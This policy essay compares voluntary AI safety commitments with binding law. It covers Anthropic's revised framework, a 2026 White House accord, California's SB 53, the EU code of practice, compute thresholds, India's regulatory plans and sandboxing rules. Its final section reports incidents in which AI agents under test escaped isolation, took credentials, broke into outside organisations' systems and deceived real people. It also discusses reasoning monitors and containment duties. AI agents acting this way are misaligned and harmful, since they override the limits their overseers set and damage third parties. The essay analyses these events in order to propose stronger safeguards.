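A company that makes a voluntary promise can also rewrite it. In its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety protections before its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete found that the promise was no longer in the policy. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. It later added that it did have capability thresholds for the fourth level, though these lacked the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally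 promised. Changing a policy as the science improves is reasonable, but Anthropic's main list of changes didn't mention this one, which appeared only in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The nonprofit METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside that autumn and published its findings, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the companies are letting evaluators in without giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. The companies seem to have partly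 kept these commitments, which a yes-or-no score would not capture.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. In the preceding months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

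The Accord has four layers of control. The companies and the administration set dates for these layers at a meeting on 3 December, which Reuters describes in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from entering other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
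| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and see that problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be more precise, better targeted and open to public verification. The Accord is better targeted because most of its signatories build frontier models, whereas the 2023 list went to both frontier developers and business software companies. The Accord's dates also help, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor.

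Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the signatories to develop standards at regular meetings. One company could therefore hire a stricter auditor than another, and both would have kept their word. The auditors also report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may never see what they find.

Suppose one of the six signatories has no auditor by New Year's Day. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* confirms that the agreement is not legally enforceable, so no regulator could fine the company and no court could order it to comply. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The company would face bad press and an awkward meeting at the White House. The administration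 buys AI services and licenses chip exports, so it could also make business harder for the company, but the companies cannot know whether it would. If the company had told investors that it had an auditor, it might also face a lawsuit for misleading them. A company that openly admitted to having no auditor would avoid such a lawsuit.

Companies that didn't sign have made no promise. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting without signing, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 pledges and scored above average on them.

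Even full compliance might not change much. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. It quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. This seems too dismissive of outside audits, which could matter a lot if they were rigorous, although the companies choose how rigorous they are.

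In June 2026 Trump ordered another voluntary scheme, under which the government examines frontier models before their public release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees the Accord as a move in the opposite direction, towards companies policing themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports on an August meeting between the White House and the largest developers about the rules for frontier models. Keeping such rules private undermines a voluntary standard, because small labs can't choose to follow rules they haven't seen.

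### Two cases of self-restraint at Anthropic

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but did not release it to the public. The company believed Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could start fixing their software. It backed the project with $100 million in usage credits (Carvão, 2026, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*).

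The restriction was temporary. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, to the general public. Amodei later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He counts from February, two months before the announcement, and estimates that Anthropic lost much of its several-month lead over rivals by waiting.

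Some observers suspected other motives. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for not having enough computing power to serve the public. It also asks who benefits when a handful of dominant companies get the best model first. Zvi's *Claude Mythos* replies that Anthropic had publicly demonstrated many of the bugs and won the cooperation of the world's biggest technology and security firms, so a bluff would quickly have backfired. This argument is convincing about the danger but doesn't settle the motive, since a delay can be both prudent and good advertising.

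The case also depended on Anthropic being ahead of its competitors. Holding back a model allows time for repairs only until a competitor releases something similar, and that competitor may be less cautious. The access restrictions also have to work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

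The second decision came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no security incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

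Anthropic paused the general release of some new models until it could better detect misuse. However, it had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Tech Trenches is sceptical of the delay because no outsider saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in its share-sale filing of 26 October, and in November the same delay was presented as an act of responsibility. The filing makes the delay more believable, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, and Tech Trenches accepts that something was moved. But the filing doesn't show how long the delay would have been without the safety concerns.

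Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A major index provider was adding the stock to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the six-week delay, though it suggests they did not see it as a disaster.

OpenAI has also slowed down. It paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks, and in late September it halted the rollout of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Developers will evidently accept delays of weeks or a few months without a law. But Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could delay that long and still be ahead. If making a model safe took a year, the company would have to let its competitors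 overtake it, and neither of Anthropic's decisions tested whether Anthropic would do that.

### Whether pledges lead to law or replace it

Voluntary measures are fast. The signatories to the Accord agreed to hire auditors within about three months. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and the Act's logging duty for credit systems will not apply until December 2027. Voluntary measures are also flexible, which matters when nobody is sure what works. Companies can try different methods, and lawmakers can copy the ones that succeed.

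For example, Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making AI more capable. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait could help lawmakers see what burdens such a rule imposes and where people try to get around it. But Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt as safety research, and hasn't said that anyone will check or publish a log. Without a log, lawmakers would have only the company's own account of how the wait worked.

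The Biden administration presented the companies' pledges as preparation for law, calling them "an important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). An executive order followed within weeks, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes the order as building on the commitments. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The pledges remained in place, but they were meant to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force, and they set no deadline for that regulation.

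The opposite worry is that pledges make binding rules look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" when he announced the Accord and has pushed back on calls for new safety rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Governments elsewhere have also become more favorable to voluntary measures. The declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, quoted by MeriTalk, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the first summit's declaration in 2023 focused heavily on safety.

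This doesn't prove that pledges delay laws, since a president who opposes regulation would probably find another argument without them. The Accord also suggests that turning the four layers into law may make sense over time, but that wording commits nobody to act. A pledge with an expiry date would put more pressure on lawmakers to decide.

Some of the people making the pledges want laws as well. In his November essay, which Zvi quotes, Amodei warned against treating self-regulation by big technology firms as "a complete solution". He called for mandatory testing and for regulators who could block a model's training or release. A company has a selfish reason to want this, because a law that binds its rivals makes its own caution less of a competitive disadvantage. It may also want a say in what the law contains. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Washington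 in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Anthropic said it would revise that part, and Amodei's essay argued that states should be free to go further than federal law.

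California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This turned a practice that companies had begun voluntarily into a binding duty. Lawmakers had about two years of published frameworks to learn from, and it was harder for companies to argue that the duty was impossible.

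## When a voluntary measure becomes law, and which systems it binds

A legislature can make a voluntary measure binding by statute, as with SB 53, or a sector regulator can add it to the rules for the firms it supervises. Less directly, a law can treat compliance with a voluntary code as evidence that a company has met a legal duty. The route determines who writes the details and what happens to a company that ignores them.

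### A regulator adopts a baseline

Under India's guidelines, sectoral regulators would enforce any baseline measures that become mandatory. Voluntary codes commonly advise companies to tell customers when they use AI. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's financial markets, already requires investment advisers to tell clients how much they use it in making investment decisions, and holds the adviser responsible for each decision. Kazim Rizvi, who runs the think tank The Dialogue, gave this example to NDTV. He thinks India is right to take its time over a general AI law while regulators deal with the risks they see.

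This route is quick because the regulator already licenses the firms and can discipline them. Sometimes the regulator doesn't need a formal rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes guidance on AI from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates. The guidance is not law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence.

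A regulator can bind only the firms it supervises. India's central bank could require lenders to keep action logs, but it could not require the same of the American developer of the model inside a loan agent. The new duty also tends to apply only to events that the older rules already covered. Schwab and colleagues point out that if an AI failure causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, nobody may have to report it, however serious it is. For example, nobody might have to report that a loan agent had wrongly refused thousands of applicants.

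### California's SB 53

When California passed SB 53 in September 2025, its legislature found that voluntary safety frameworks were not enough, because not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. AGORA's database of AI laws gives the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. In it, the developer must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures models it hasn't released. The framework must also cover the risks of the developer using its own models internally.

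Under the law, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This rule would expose changes like Anthropic's quiet removal of its promise about fourth-level protections. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

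SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework a developer must publish. The developer still decides which capabilities are too dangerous and which protections are good enough. Because breaking a specific promise is now illegal, a company's lawyers may advise it to promise less or to use vaguer terms. Publication limits this problem somewhat, since journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks and notice when one becomes vaguer.

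A developer must have a framework if it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations (the individual calculations a computer performs) and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer that meets only the first condition has lighter duties. It must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

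The bill was stricter in some respects before it passed. According to a California State Assembly committee, legislators responded to opponents by dropping the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluding models below the computation threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. One change made the bill stricter. An earlier draft, described in another Assembly analysis, defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, while the final law lowers that number to 50.

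### The EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must test it, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice from July 2025 supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code after several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and academics. Twenty-six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

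Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. A signatory can use the code to show the European Commission that it complies, while other companies have to show this in other ways. A signatory that skips a test the code calls for hasn't broken the law merely by doing so, but it has lost its easiest evidence of compliance, and the Commission can ask what it did instead.

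Even full adherence to the code is only evidence that a company complies with the Act. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have a stronger status because a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. Schwab and colleagues note that no such standard yet exists for general-purpose models.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and gave codes a smaller role. Until then, the Commission could give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have made it hard to comply in any other way. Schwab and colleagues report that the amendment removed this power on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect". A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission now helps to prepare codes and assesses whether they are adequate. It can add common rules only if it finds a code inadequate. Developers therefore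 have some reason to keep the code adequate, since the Commission could otherwise write its own rules.

California lets each developer write its own framework and penalises the developer for breaking it. The EU had outsiders write its code of practice, which makes the text harder to weaken, but breaking the code is not an offence in itself. A law that combined outside drafting with California's penalty would be stricter than either approach.

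### Counting training computation

A law also has to define which systems it covers. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The criteria for the review are sensible: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply to them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

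Training computation does well on the first two criteria. A developer can estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by 6. The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

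For a model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The table compares such a model with a much smaller one, which has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Training computation | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with California's 10^26 |
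|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 times the threshold | 72% of the threshold |
| Smaller model | 2.7 × 10^24 | 27% of the threshold | 2.7% of the threshold |

The larger model would fall under the EU's systemic-risk duties but not under SB 53. SB 53 might soon cover it too, because California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total operations. A little more than 2.8 × 10^25 further operations would put the model over the law's threshold.

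The formula gives only an estimate. Many recent models use a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the calculation. If the larger model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 7.2 × 10^24, below both thresholds. An outsider who knew only the model's advertised size would overestimate the figure tenfold, so verification depends on the developer's records.

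The thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, a provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the authorities can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. South Korea uses 10^26 operations, but a model must also be at the state of the art and meet a test of how severe its effects could be. SB 1047, the failed 2024 predecessor to California's SB 53, combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A cost condition covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. This helps small developers, but training cost is a poor guide to danger.

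### A small model with a lot of autonomy

Suppose the bank builds its loan agent on the smaller model and lets it pay out loans without approval. The agent is a high-autonomy system, but its model falls far below both computation thresholds. The EU would still regulate the agent as a high-risk system because it scores individuals' credit. SB 53 would not apply, and the Act's duties for models with systemic risk would apply only if the authorities designated the model as one.

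Lowering the computation threshold would be a clumsy way to cover the agent, because its autonomy comes from the software around the model and the access the bank has given it, neither of which requires more training. Counting the computation used to run the model wouldn't help much either. Processing a billion tokens of loan applications would take roughly 6 × 10^19 operations, about 1/45,000 of what the model's training took.

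A law could instead use a scale of autonomy, such as the four levels in the Canadian government's guide. Another published scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang, researchers at the University of Washington, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). Its five levels describe the role left to the user:

1. An operator directs the agent's work.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with it.
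3. A consultant gives advice when the agent asks for it.
4. An approver signs off only on risky steps or those specified in advance.
5. An observer watches and can stop the agent.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. The bank could move its agent from level 4 to level 5 by switching off an approval screen, without changing the model.

These autonomy scales are useful to engineers, but they make weak legal thresholds because a system's level can change with how people use it, as when an approver stops reading the requests and becomes an observer. Legislators have so far avoided the problem. SB 53 mentions that AI models vary in their level of autonomy, but doesn't set a level at which any duty begins.

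Permissions are easier to check. A regulator could apply a rule to any agent that can pay out more than a certain sum, delete records or change its own access rights without approval. An inspector could check for these permissions by looking at the agent's accounts and credentials. A company could most obviously avoid such a rule by dividing the permissions among several agents. If the limit were $1,000 per agent, a bank could run ten agents that each pay out $900, so the law would have to add up the permissions of agents that work together.

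Tested capability is closer to what people fear from a frontier model, such as help building a biological weapon. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer can't be sure in advance whether the law will cover it. Legislators also have to decide which test results count as failing. Schwab and colleagues found that official documents usually name a type of test without giving a benchmark or a failing score. Only two of the provisions they collected call for "human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

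The size of the possible harm is a good reason to regulate but is hard to apply as a threshold. SB 53 uses it to define which risks a framework must cover, not which companies need one. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as carrying out a cyberattack or theft with no meaningful human oversight. Autonomy therefore matters in California, but only for models above the computation threshold. The bank's agent would fall outside SB 53 however much damage it could do, because its model is too small.

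| Threshold | When is the answer known? | How could an outsider check? | What could it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Roughly, before training | Inspect the developer's records | Small models with dangerous skills or access |
| Tested capability | After at least some training | Repeat the tests | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Degree of autonomy | When someone designs the agent | Watch how people supervise it | Approvals given without reading |
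| Permissions | When the deployer grants access | Inspect accounts and credentials | Access divided among several agents |
| Possible harm | Only as an estimate | Review the developer's reasoning | Harm spread over many small incidents |

A sensible law would use more than one of these criteria. Computation gives regulators a simple way to decide which developers must run capability tests, and they can use the results to decide what protections those developers need. For agents, permissions are the better starting point because a deployer controls them and an inspector can see them.

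Regulators also need to know which models exist. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register frontier models with the government before deployment, giving details such as their size, training computation and test results. Businesses such as the bank would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered, which would help to enforce the rule because unregistered models would lose customers. The proposal is for models, so the register would also have to record agents' permissions if it were to cover the bank's own system.

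### India's change of course

Until recently, India's government didn't think it needed an AI law. In its guidelines of 5 November 2025, it preferred targeted amendments to existing laws. Sinha reported that S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, called this a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". In December 2025, Krishnan said the ministry was not planning a dedicated AI law.

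In February 2026 the government tightened the existing rules, giving online platforms three hours to remove AI-generated content after a court or competent authority flagged it. By July, Krishnan no longer thought such changes would be enough, and said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

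On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* notes that he was speaking at the launch of a World Bank report, which recommended that poorer countries rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws. Krishnan replied that times had changed since the Bank wrote the report, and that people now describe the existential risks far more explicitly.

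Also in October, Vaishnaw told a conference in Delhi that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" and now warranted a law. He did not mean a legal threshold. Hindustan Times reports that he gave no details of the law's scope, regulator or penalties. He still supports the techno-legal approach. In Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, he argues that a law alone cannot regulate AI and that industry will have to carry out most of the rules.

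The paper had still not appeared in early December. An official told Hindustan Times that the ministry kept having to update it, most recently because of new AI research on encryption. This isn't a very good reason for delay, since the same official said the framework would leave the detailed rules to sector regulators and contain only broad principles, which shouldn't need rewriting after every discovery.

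Reports conflict on whether the government plans a standalone AI law and how far drafting has progressed. NDTV has reported that frontier models may get a separate safety framework, under which developers might have to show that their safeguards work before releasing a model, possibly through sandbox testing. NDTV Profit reports that the government is considering separate requirements for the most powerful models and that the draft law is in its final stages. But in another NDTV report, officials said the government would rather use existing laws than create a standalone regime, and would start drafting legislation only after a public consultation.

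Both accounts of the content could be true if the government amends existing laws for most AI and adds a few new powers for frontier models. One official gave NDTV a good reason for doing this. In June the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models on national security grounds, and lifted the restrictions soon afterwards. The official said the US had relied on executive powers, which the Indian system doesn't allow without legislation. India would therefore need to pass a law before it could stop a dangerous model quickly.

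### Binding the model or the deployment

Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, thinks India should keep rules voluntary for models and make them binding for deployments. He told Shinde that India mostly uses other countries' models, so a blanket law would burden startups that had no part in training them. He would apply the binding rules to companies that use AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He would change his view if an Indian lab trained a model at frontier scale, or if a deployed system caused systemic harm.

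There are good reasons to regulate AI where it is used. The same model can write poems and decide loans, and only the loans need rules about fair lending. A regulator in Mumbai can also inspect an Indian bank far more easily than an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

Most governments outside the US and China already tend toward this approach. Schwab and colleagues collected official provisions on general-purpose AI from twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including India, the UK, Japan and the EU. The provisions cover risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting.

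| Kind of provision | Number found | How many bind |
|---|---|---|
| All provisions | 382 | 85, or 22% |
| Testing and verification | 136 | 6 |
| Prohibitions on a use of AI | 90 | About half |
| Prohibitions on a capability | 24 | About a fifth |
| Serious-incident reporting | 27 | Only 3 set both a deadline and a consequence |

Prohibitions on uses are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on capabilities, and more likely to be binding. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Only the EU and South Korea make any duty depend on a property of the model itself, such as the amount of computation used to train it. The paper's abstract reports no binding duty outside the EU for a developer to evaluate its model, but its detailed findings include one in South Korea.

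These figures count the provisions governments have written but don't measure how well they work. Schwab and colleagues usually counted each section of a document as one provision, however strict or weak it was. They also left out companies' own pledges, so voluntary measures are even more common than the table suggests.

Deployment rules may not be enough, despite their popularity. A model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. A bank can test whether its agent treats applicants fairly, but it can't practically find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a hundred banks use the model, it makes more sense for the developer to test for this once.

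Some harm also happens before anyone deploys a model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during its capability tests. It recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A law that bound only banks and other deployers would not have applied to any of these events, which is a strong argument against leaving measures at the model layer entirely voluntary. Mangalwedhe's exception for systemic harm would not prevent such harm, because the law would tighten only after it had occurred.

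Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the testing specialist who wants binding rules for frontier AI, says industry bodies can agree on benchmarks but can't provide independent accountability. He also thinks Indian regulators have their own reasons to test foreign models, because these may handle Indian languages, accents or castes badly.

Mangalwedhe doesn't want to leave testing to the developers either. He told Shinde that India lacks people and laboratories able to reproduce failures independently, and that "law should follow a body that can actually test". Other governments have created the testing body first, and the law has mostly not followed. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body with a mandate to evaluate AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. India would do better to create the testing body and its legal powers at the same time.

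In the meantime, India could bind deployers through its sector regulators and ask little of foreign developers. California already requires the largest ones to publish safety frameworks and risk summaries. An Indian rule could require them to give the same documents, along with results from tests in Indian languages, to the regulator of any bank or hospital that uses their models. Small developers would have nothing extra to do, and regulators would no longer have to rely on a bank's or hospital's account of a model it didn't build.

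## Mandatory sandboxing

A regulator that asks for test results also has to decide how developers may run the tests. A common answer is a sandbox, which can mean either a containment sandbox, which isolates the system, or a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised trial under relaxed or clarified rules. In a containment sandbox, a bank's loan agent would process invented applicants and pay out pretend money. In a regulatory sandbox, it might lend real money to a few hundred real customers under the central bank's supervision.

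A sandboxing rule can easily confuse supervised trials with isolating the model. According to NDTV, India may require sandbox testing before frontier models are released, but the term could mean either. India's guidelines use "sandbox" for supervised trials, so a developer could argue that a trial with real users satisfied the rule, even if nothing isolated the model.

Researchers also use the word "sandbox" inconsistently. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, found it applied to simulators, digital copies of physical equipment, isolated computers and supervised trials. They point out that a regulatory sandbox cannot by itself show that a system is technically sound or safe to deploy.

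### Regulatory sandboxes in the EU and India

The UK's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016. The government's chief scientific adviser had suggested the idea, with clinical trials in mind. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) explains how the EU adapted it. Every member state must set up at least one AI sandbox, and the original deadline was 2 August 2026. A company agrees a plan with the national authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time before selling it. Small companies and start-ups get priority.

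The duty falls on governments, and companies can choose whether to take part. Ahern doubts that many will want to. The authority cannot relax the Act's rules during the trial, and finishing it does not create a legal presumption that the system complies. A company may also worry about showing confidential plans to a regulator. If national authorities interpret the Act differently, companies could seek out the most lenient sandbox.

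Article 57 of the Act gives participants some protection. A company that follows its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. It also receives written proof of what it did and an exit report, which it can show to whoever later assesses the system. The public sees the exit report only if the company and the authority both agree.

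India's guidelines also recommend regulatory sandboxes. If a regulator relaxes a rule for a company, the public should get evidence in return. For the loan agent, a useful published report would give the number of applications, the error rate for each group of applicants, the complaints, and how often staff had to step in. Without it, other banks could not learn from the trial, and rejected applicants could not judge whether relaxing the rule had been fair.

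Regulatory sandboxes mainly help companies reach the market. Ahern found little research on whether they work. Financial sandboxes seem to attract investment, but the evidence that they increase competition is mixed, and they help only the few firms that get in. The case for making sandboxes mandatory rests on containment rather than on these market benefits, and it became much stronger in the summer of 2026.

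### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. The test measured how well the models could attack software, so OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the internet. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The dates in the table come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

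| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission during training | One internal OpenAI team |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service | OpenAI's security team, which repaired the service without realising the wider significance |
| By 8 July | Tests resumed and agents regained internet access | No alert until 19 July |
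| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped the activity and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigated an alert, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed its role | OpenAI's security monitoring |

Ten members of the US House of Representatives complained that OpenAI had been unaware of the break-in for roughly a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The delay of nearly eight weeks between the first warning and the alert on 19 July is more worrying. It happened because what one team saw in May did not reach the leaders who handled the outage in July.

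OpenAI was already using software to monitor models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it started reviewing 141,006 runs and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that built the tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the organisations on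 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August among transcripts that the first review had missed. The fault had therefore gone unnoticed for about half a year. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The fault also affected more than one developer. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a similar incident in a test that Irregular ran for OpenAI, and reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario.

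The third organisation to report a failure was a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its agents acted against real people and systems during tests in July, after AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, and that no agent tried to escape its environment. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI responded much better than either company, but three days is still a long time for an agent to deceive strangers, and AISI had no monitor on the test itself.

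The details of a sandboxing duty matter a great deal. A law that only required "a sandbox" would not have stopped the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had one and had tested it. It might not have stopped Anthropic's incidents either, because Anthropic thought its tests were isolated.

### What a containment duty would require

After its incidents, Anthropic wrote a set of practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and adopted them itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The new practices would make a good first draft of a law. Together with lessons from OpenAI and AISI, they suggest these requirements:

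| Requirement | What the tester would do | The failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Block every outside connection except the one to the model, and check this before each test | Anthropic's tests had internet access that nobody intended |
| Limited credentials | Keep passwords and access keys outside the sandbox | OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for other systems |
| A solvable task | Confirm that the agent can finish the task within the rules | Agents that are stuck look for ways around the rules |
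| A stated scope | Tell the agent which systems it may and may not touch | Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to look |
| Live monitoring | Watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it leaves the scope | OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests |
| A record of the test | Keep the configuration, the logs and the names of those who approved it | Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts with internet access |
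| Authority to stop | Name who can halt a run and who can approve a restart | OpenAI's early warnings did not lead to a halt |

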